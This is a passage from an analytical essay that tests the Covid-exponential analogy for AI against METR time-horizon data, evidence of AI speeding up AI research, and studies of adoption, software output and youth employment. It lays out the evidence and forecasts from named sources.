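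Read also expected the excitement about AI to "bottom out later this year or early next", as people discovered the practical limits of AI agents and got used to them. He had watched enthusiasm rise in 2023, give way to a backlash, revive in early 2025 and sink again that summer after OpenAI released a disappointing GPT-5. He placed Shumer's essay near another peak.

Some of those limits have appeared. In October AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cited a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. It also cited a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Investors sold AI shares in November. But that month Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record, and one of its mathematicians, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous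 open problem in mathematics. This does not look like the bottom of a cycle, although Read's forecast still has a few months to go.

His belief that opinion was settling on "transformative but not apocalyptic" has held up less well. Since he wrote that, the United States and China have agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence", a senator has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Jurkovic has told his family that humanity's chances are about even.

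## Whether AI progress has a growth rate that can be extrapolated

A doubling time is useful for prediction only if something holds it steady. The rate at which infected people passed on Covid depended on how many others they met and how easily the virus spread, so cases kept doubling every few days as long as people kept to their usual habits. An epidemiologist could explain why cases doubled every three days rather than every thirty, and what would have to change for growth to stop.

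The growth rate of AI capability is an observed regularity that can speed up, slow down or stop, because progress depends on people continuing to add computing power, data and ideas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Somebody had to decide to pay for each doubling. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, but this kind of feedback loop depends on customers and investors, who can change their minds.

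An observed regularity can still be worth relying on without a mechanism like contagion behind it. Chipmakers planned for decades on Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For AI, it is therefore useful to know how regular progress has been so far, and on what measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best candidate for a growth rate is METR's time horizon, which both Schrittwieser and Shumer used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced it. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster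 takes eight hours.

Next they timed people. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded at it. (The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.) AI models then attempted each task about eight times, and for each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

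p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the length of the task, and β describes how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The last step was to plot the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which is nearly 12 doublings. The best-fitting line gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

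A 50% success rate is a low bar for delegating work. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter, so a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% could complete only 20- to 30-minute tasks at 80%. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same pace as the 50% horizon, so requiring more reliability delays when a model can do a given task but hardly changes the growth rate.

### A doubling time that keeps moving

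Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, and Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that it had sped up again by August 2025. Their estimates for different periods vary a good deal:

| Period | Doubling time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | Kwa and colleagues, METR's tasks |
| 2024 | 185 days | Greenblatt, METR's tasks |
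| 2024 | 143 days | Kwa and colleagues, METR's tasks |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | about 70 days | Kwa and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | Greenblatt, METR's tasks |

Kwa and colleagues suspected that the task-length estimates in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, were too low for the easy tasks, which would make progress look faster than it was. Even on METR's own tasks, two estimates for the same year differ by six weeks, so a doubling time fitted to a single year is not very precise. By November 2026 the popular figure for the doubling time was four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats from MIT Technology Review.

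The horizon estimates became much less certain in 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, it had guessed the human times for many of them, and the best models were solving nearly everything else.

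An interval that wide is consistent with almost any growth rate. Anthropic released the two models two and a half months apart, so a rise from five hours to 12 means the horizon was doubling every two months. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, there was hardly any growth, and if it was 66, the horizon was doubling every three weeks. This range exaggerates the uncertainty about the trend, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's estimate and leave the ratio between them much the same. Even so, a single new point on the graph can reveal little about the growth rate.

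In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous outsider, redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time. This possible bias remains untested.

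In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take half an hour are about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if AI improves at a constant pace, its horizon will appear to grow faster in the easier range, so part of any apparent acceleration there may come from the choice of tasks.

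METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, ends "and are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### What the measure leaves out

O'Neill and colleagues treat a doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of capability. They project that AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, though they add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. METR's numbers support only a narrower claim about the length of tasks a model can do, and only for tasks of a particular kind.

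METR's test tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic score, as METR acknowledges, and AI does worse on messier work. The human times also come from people who are new to the problem. On some of METR's own programming jobs, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour horizon is best read as two hours of a new hire's work, which someone who knows the code might finish in 20 minutes.

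These gaps affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends in these fields, but very different horizons.

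If AI's horizon grows at the same rate on all tasks, a lower horizon on some of them is just a delay. In Naam's comparison, benchmark extrapolations exceeded AI's horizon on OpenAI's internal work by a factor of 33, or about five doublings. Real work would then lag the benchmarks by 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or by 20 months if it doubles every four.

But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would be a much more serious objection. He says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The extrapolations gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Four months is a short time to establish a trend, and the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction from other test scores. But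 if the gap keeps growing, AI has a slower growth rate on real work than on tests, and METR's doubling time is the wrong one to use in the analogy.

METR also found tasks on which models showed no sign of near-human performance. For the November update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended work. Companies train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, which is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm.

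### Three weeks of Covid in AI time

In Shumer's opening, about three weeks separate ordinary life from closed offices. At one doubling every three days, that is seven doublings. The table shows how long AI's time horizon would need for the same growth:

| Covid, doubling every 3 days | Number of doublings | AI, doubling every 7 months | AI, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.3 | 16 months | 9 months |
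| Three weeks | 7 | 49 months | 28 months |
| 30 days | 10 | 70 months | 40 months |

Seven doublings would turn a 12-hour horizon into 1,536 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. That would be an enormous change, but it would take years. Counting from Shumer's February 2026 essay, AI's equivalent of mid-March 2020 would arrive in June 2028 at the faster rate and in March 2030 at the slower one.

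AI may reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) sooner than METR first projected. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and reaching 167 hours from there would take 3.8 more doublings. That would happen in about May 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in spring 2028 if each takes seven. Both dates depend on the 12-hour estimate, which is itself uncertain.

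The growth rate alone therefore does not support the idea that the world will change within weeks. Someone could still defend that idea by arguing that change comes suddenly when models cross a threshold of reliability. Amodei's 25-step jobs go from usually failing to almost always succeeding after a small improvement in each step, and a company might reorganise a department in the month that a model first becomes reliable enough. But we can't tell from METR's doubling time where such a threshold lies or when a model will cross it, so a person who expects upheaval by the summer needs other evidence for the date.

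### Limits, near and far

Coogan objected to the analogy because Covid infections followed a logistic curve. He is right about the curve, but a limit matters only if it is near. In Klein's example, a ceiling of 8 billion cases made no practical difference for the first 60 days.

Coogan does not think AI is near its ceiling. If AI's power depends on energy, he reasons, humanity could increase its energy use by 13 orders of magnitude before it captured all the sun's output. Because AI now accounts for less than 1% of human energy use, its own use could grow by perhaps 15 orders of magnitude. That is about 50 doublings, which would take 29 years at seven months each. He expects people to experience this growth as a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

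Money is a tighter limit than energy. If training a leading model now costs the $5 billion to $10 billion that Amodei predicted, another hundredfold increase would bring the cost to between $500 billion and $1 trillion. It is hard to see many more increases of that size unless AI has made the economy much larger by then. Progress could continue on better ideas alone, but probably not at the same rate.

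METR's data cannot show how close AI progress is to its limit. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowing, and because a logistic curve fitted only to early growth can predict very different limits after tiny changes in the data. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they are not evidence that the limit is far away, because the graph would look the same if growth were about to slow.

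Covid case counts soon departed from exponential curves that had fitted them well, and not because the virus was running out of people to infect. Heroy fitted exponential curves to case counts in US cities. The curves nearly always predicted one day ahead better than a straight line did, but the line was more often better at predicting five days ahead. If cases double every three days, five days is less than two doublings. Two doublings of AI's horizon take eight to 14 months, so the Covid record is a poor argument for projecting METR's trend even a year or two ahead without considering what people might do in the meantime, such as restricting AI, as Sanders and Casar propose, or no longer paying for it.

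Predicting when AI will reach a given ability requires knowing how far it has to go as well as how fast it is improving. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written before GPT-5 came out, compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. Anyone who watches only the boat's speed will misjudge when it will arrive. People test AI on the tasks it is eligible to attempt, so they never measure how far it is from work such as managing a room of eight-year-olds or writing a tightly plotted novel. One reader replied that many of these are problems of access more than of intelligence, because nobody has given an AI a team's emails or authority over a class. Both could be right, and in either case the METR graph doesn't measure the remaining distance.

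### When AI works on AI

All of this assumes that people set the pace of AI progress. If Shumer is right that AI now helps to build its successors, AI progress is more like contagion. Its doubling time could even shrink, whereas an ordinary epidemic's stays the same while it spreads freely.

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 looking for this effect at Anthropic, studying internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. More computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further within a year.

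The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's account for the strongest part of the case.

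It is also unclear whether the data show a single jump or a lasting change of slope. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation, because including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) A single jump would bring all later forecast dates forward by the same few months, while a steeper slope would bring distant ones forward by years.

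In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and only the improvement in methods has sped up. If the two contributed equally before, methods must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If computing power contributed half as much as methods, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

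Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. That gives a range of four to nine, which she raises to about ten because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about 12. The two figures are close, but hers depends on assumptions she calls very uncertain, and people are not reliable judges of their own productivity.

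Even a doubled pace would be much slower than Covid's. If it applied to the time horizon, it would cut the doubling time from seven months to three and a half, and seven doublings would still take two years. The speed-up has to compound to get from years to weeks. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take about 16 months instead of 28, and the seventh takes one month. If each takes half as long as the one before, all seven take eight months and the seventh takes two days, which is faster than the virus. These percentages are invented, but they show why people who worry about self-improvement consider the average doubling time of the past decade irrelevant.

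Epoch AI's October 2026 test is evidence against rapid compounding. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes, and Epoch asked models that had never seen it to invent a method as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

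The two results are compatible, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. The uselessness of METR's AI-designed evaluations suggests that people still have to judge what to work on. Compounding could continue until research reached that limit, and could resume if models learned to do the remaining work.

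Measures of AI progress conflict on whether it is accelerating. OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, show a break from the earlier trend, but two indices of capability do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesised on 5 December that this gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

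Forecasters nevertheless moved their dates a long way after the Anthropic report. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline was now an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz shares much of the alarm but thought some people had updated too far. He told readers to prepare both for upheaval in 2027 and for things still being mostly normal in 2029, a wide range that is hard to reconcile with a known growth rate.

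### Steady progress that looks sudden

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. People could solve all of its environments, but the foundation reported that leading AI models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It had also scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, in a run that ARC Prize verified. Someone who followed only this test would think that AI had gone from almost no ability to expert ability in eight months.

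A score can jump like that even if the underlying ability improves steadily. For example, on a test where every problem takes 100 steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that errs on 5% of steps would solve 0.6% of the problems. If its error rate then halved four times, its score would rise to 8%, 28%, 53% and 73%. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but those before the model reached 0.6% would barely have changed the score.

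The choice of problems adds to the effect. Kwa and colleagues point out that designers often select tasks that current models fail, so scores on a new test start near zero. Once scores reach 100%, the test can't measure further progress. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model gained almost 30 points from a change of setup, so some apparent improvement in models can come from the setup instead.

None of this proves that the underlying progress on ARC-AGI-3 was steady, and halving the error rate four times in eight months would be fast by any standard. But a sudden gain on one test is weak evidence of a sudden gain in AI generally, so METR's attempt to put many tasks on one scale is worthwhile.

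### Schrittwieser's predictions so far

In September 2025, Schrittwieser extrapolated the trend to specific dates, so his forecast is a small test of whether the trend predicts anything. He expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. If that means a 50% time horizon of eight hours, he was right by February, when METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the confidence interval includes values below eight. If it means an 80% time horizon, he was probably too early. In Todd's record, that horizon reached three hours only in April, and reaching eight by the end of June would have required a doubling time of less than two months.

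His prediction that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026 looks doubtful with a few weeks left. Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the models' work as it would a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The test covered one small organisation, not many industries. Still, the best model had nearly equalled professionals a year earlier on GDPval, whose tasks are neatly packaged, whereas Epoch's tasks required models to find the context themselves.

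He also predicted that models would often outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. "Many tasks" is vague enough that people may still disagree after that date about whether he was right. Someone could argue that models already outperform experts in mathematics, while a sceptic could wait for them to do so in a field where computers can't check the answers.

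## How fast capability turns into effects on work and daily life

A virus spreads without anyone's consent, and people caught Covid just by eating in a restaurant. A technology spreads only if people buy it, trust it, get permission to use it and fit it into their work, and somebody can refuse or delay at each step. Because of this difference, AI models could keep improving on schedule while ordinary life changes only years later.

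Pedro Pavón, who teaches AI law, argued in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid was "indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement cycles, liability rules and organisational inertia. He added that Covid didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince anyone it was real. That was true by late March 2020, but many people still needed convincing in February.

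The Covid vaccine is a better comparison for AI than the virus, because people had to invent it, approve it, manufacture it and agree to take it. Dario Amodei mentioned the vaccine in a February 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that getting it to everyone took a year and a half, and that people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine became available. He thinks most uses of AI will spread more easily than that, but not instantly.

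### What slows AI down

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor turned this objection into a theory in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out their four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to suit them, which is diffusion in the full sense.

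Faster chips shorten the first stage but do little to speed up the last. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models. In slides for a talk about the essay, he gave the timescale for AI's transformative effects as "over decades".

Unreliability is the first source of delay that most users notice. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and checking an AI's attempt takes 40 minutes. If the attempt fails, the worker still has to do the job. The expected time is 40 + 60(1 − p) minutes, where p is the AI's success rate, so AI saves time only if p is above two-thirds. At 60% it wastes four minutes, and at 70% it saves two. If checking took only ten minutes, AI would save time at any success rate above about 17%. That helps explain why programmers, who can run code to see if it works, adopted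 AI so early.

Patel's experience suggests that adoption depends on more than a model's success rate. He rates models seven out of ten at finding good clips in his interview transcripts, but he still hires people to do it because he can't coach a model over several months as he would an employee.

Liability makes people spend more time checking AI's work. A lawyer who signs an AI's draft is responsible for its mistakes, so she has to read it. Regulation adds delays that better models alone can't remove. When Amodei told Klein in 2024 that AI could speed up drug discovery, Klein replied that much of the time goes into testing compounds on mice, monkeys and people (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*).

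Procurement also slows adoption a great deal in large companies. Amodei told Patel that when one of them buys Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, lawyers, security staff and compliance staff have to approve it. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. He said start-ups and enthusiasts adopt a new product many months before a large food distributor does.

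Reorganisation takes even longer. Nicolle Weeks, in *Fact checking AI claims* (2026), says electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing. Her more recent example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which began testing an AI assistant for its financial advisers in 2021 and finished introducing it in 2023. But the assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so at least some of that time was spent waiting for a better model.

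Physical work is the clearest example of a delay between capability and effect, since a chatbot can't fix a boiler. Shumer conceded that robots are "not quite there yet". He also said that compliance, liability and institutional inertia would slow adoption in heavily regulated industries. Pavón wrote that Shumer's essay leaves out obstacles such as compliance requirements. That is unfair, because Shumer lists several of the obstacles Pavón names, though he treats them as a way for workers to gain time.

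### Why it might be quick anyway

Software spreads faster than earlier technologies because much of what it needs is already in place. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, whereas factory owners who wanted electricity had to install wiring and buy new machines. Adoption has been very fast, with more than a billion people using AI four years after ChatGPT came out. But asking a chatbot for a recipe is a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around one.

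Patel gave Amodei a more radical reply, that "diffusion is cope". He complained that when a model can't do something, people blame slow adoption instead of the model. He argued that an AI should be easier to hire than a person, because it can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who has vetted one copy can use any number of others. Yet companies constantly go through the trouble of hiring people, and the world pays workers more than $50 trillion a year.

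If Patel is right, adoption is slow because the models aren't good enough yet, and AI that could replace an employee would spread quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies that even excellent AI would spread slowly. The two views lead to similar predictions for 2026 but very different ones for the years after a breakthrough.

Amodei took a position in between. He described two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and one for their spread through the economy. His evidence for the second was Anthropic's roughly tenfold yearly revenue growth, though he guessed it would slow somewhat in 2026. His hunch was that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one or two years. He said trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five.

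He limits Anthropic's spending on computing power because of this uncertainty. If the company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic would need to order computing power years ahead to match. He refuses to order that much because the company would go bankrupt if revenue came to $800 billion instead. He runs one of the leading AI companies and expects the technology very soon, but he isn't willing to risk the company on a guess about when customers will use it.

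AI agents may also remove some of the obstacles to their own adoption. One of Amodei's examples was old checking software that a company must rewrite before it can use Claude Code. Claude can do the rewriting, which shortens the delay, but some delay remains because somebody has to ask it to.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that adoption is slow, particularly where safety is critical, but objects to using that to play down AI's impact. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not stop AI companies from using AI on their own research. Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. If that trend continues, very capable systems could arrive before most of the economy has absorbed the current ones.

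### A smooth process with sudden effects

Steady improvement can also reach the public in jumps. Amodei gave ChatGPT as an example when he spoke to Klein in 2024. In the quiet years before its release, he had wondered whether he was right about the technology but wrong about its economic value. Then, he said, three years of pent-up excitement arrived at once.

Amodei said such a jump happens when either the technology reaches a critical point or the public happens to be paying attention. The checking example illustrates a critical point. A model that improves from 60% to 70% goes from wasting time to saving it, and everyone with a similar job may switch at around the same time. ChatGPT's jump depended at least as much on packaging, because it let anyone talk to a model. Amodei compared predicting the next jump to predicting which musician will become popular.

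This is the best available defence of the February 2020 analogy against people who point to slow adoption so far. But the jump after ChatGPT's release was in use and attention. Whether jobs will change as abruptly is a separate question, on which economists now have several years of data.

### More code, but not much more software

The effects should appear first in software, because programmers have the best tools and the fewest obstacles. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common, and compared what the two did next.

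Their estimates cover three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The effect shrinks at every stage between writing code and releasing a product:

| Stage of production | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
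| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Excluding agents that work alone, AI raised coding activity by 140% but software releases by only 30%. The usual summary compares the same 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which includes those agents. That is slightly unfair to AI, because the researchers did not estimate releases for agents that work alone. Eastwood reported for MIT Sloan, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that they left these agents out because the agents cannot release software directly.

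Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller growth in finished output than in code to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. A simple version with a single stage and invented equal weights is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where Y is finished output, A is code and H is human effort, all starting at 1. Doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26% unless people also got through more work or AI took over part of theirs.

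New apps also became more common in some of the four app marketplaces the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be low quality, or users may take a while to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the estimates could partly reflect a burst of enthusiasm or a new project. The researchers tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools that don't use AI. They could not see most internal company software, where some of the largest gains might be.

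He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied one such company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they began using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change as a baseline.

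The company reached its target in the tenth month, when developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute only part of that increase to AI, enough to raise output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and grew as the developer used it more. Stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the researchers think these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time.

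Ten months is quick for a reorganisation, but this company had unusual advantages. It put no limit on AI spending and wanted its staff to experiment, so He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. Even at this company, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% is statistically uncertain. Shumer's main example was a new app, and Pavón had complained that his essay ignores legacy systems. The smaller gain in older repositories is some evidence that those systems matter.

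Code review is a bottleneck that AI can ease. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't establish whether the added code was useful or whether problems will surface later.

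### What has happened to jobs

The widest-reaching US evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), whose paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or do. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%.

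Young workers are the exception. Over that period, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. The exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is largest in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them.

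That pattern fits AI well, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, say that it is not a causal estimate. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reported research suggesting a rival explanation, that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. The gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found persists after controls for remote work, which weakens that explanation for these data but doesn't rule out others.

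The evidence from France is more tentative. The French Treasury reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers that could be linked to AI. It adds that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time has passed.

In November 2026 Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was behind the fall in Canada's youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier study by the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's potential exposure to AI. Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, found that the weakness in the youth job market was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate exceeded 20% by mid-2026.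 Few teenagers work as junior analysts or programmers, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

The Canadian findings don't refute the American ones. A general slump in youth hiring could hide an additional effect on jobs exposed to AI, and in the United States youth employment in less exposed jobs grew. Still, anyone who saw only the fall in Canadian youth hiring and blamed AI for it would probably be wrong.

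Company announcements are an even less reliable guide. The French Treasury found that the first redundancies attributed to AI were mostly in finance and IT, but that some firms cite AI to hide other reasons for cutting staff.

Surveys of firms help explain why total employment has held up. Genre and Parpais (2026) reported a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms with at least 20 employees, conducted between 25 February and 3 April 2026. Two-thirds used generative AI, including firms that were only experimenting, but just 31% of the users, or about one firm in five overall, had already seen productivity gains. The surveyed firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

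These are managers' impressions and forecasts, and a separate survey of euro-area firms suggests the opposite. Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, though expanding firms may have more money to spend on AI. Neither survey can show how AI affected employment, but the French survey establishes that most firms can adopt AI before most of them gain much from it.

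### Shumer's claims after ten months

Shumer made several claims about capability and jobs in February 2026, with different deadlines:

| Claim | Due | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If AI "kind of works" on a task, it will do it almost perfectly in six months | August 2026 | Too strong: leading models later averaged 65% on Epoch AI's own work |
| The capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of the year | December 2026 | Defensible for software, unproven for most office work |
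| Other office workers will go through what programmers did, in one to five years | February 2027 to February 2031 | Open: fewer young people hired in exposed US jobs, but no broad job losses |
| AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years (Amodei's prediction) | February 2027 to February 2031, counting from the essay | Open, but a long way off |

The last claim is the easiest to compare with data, but the comparison is loose because the Stanford gap measures the difference between two groups of young workers, not the number of jobs AI has eliminated. That gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach 50% around mid-2033, more than two years after the deadline. Shumer could object that a straight line is the wrong way to project an exponential technology, but his argument would then depend on employment starting to fall much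 faster than it has, which better models alone don't guarantee.

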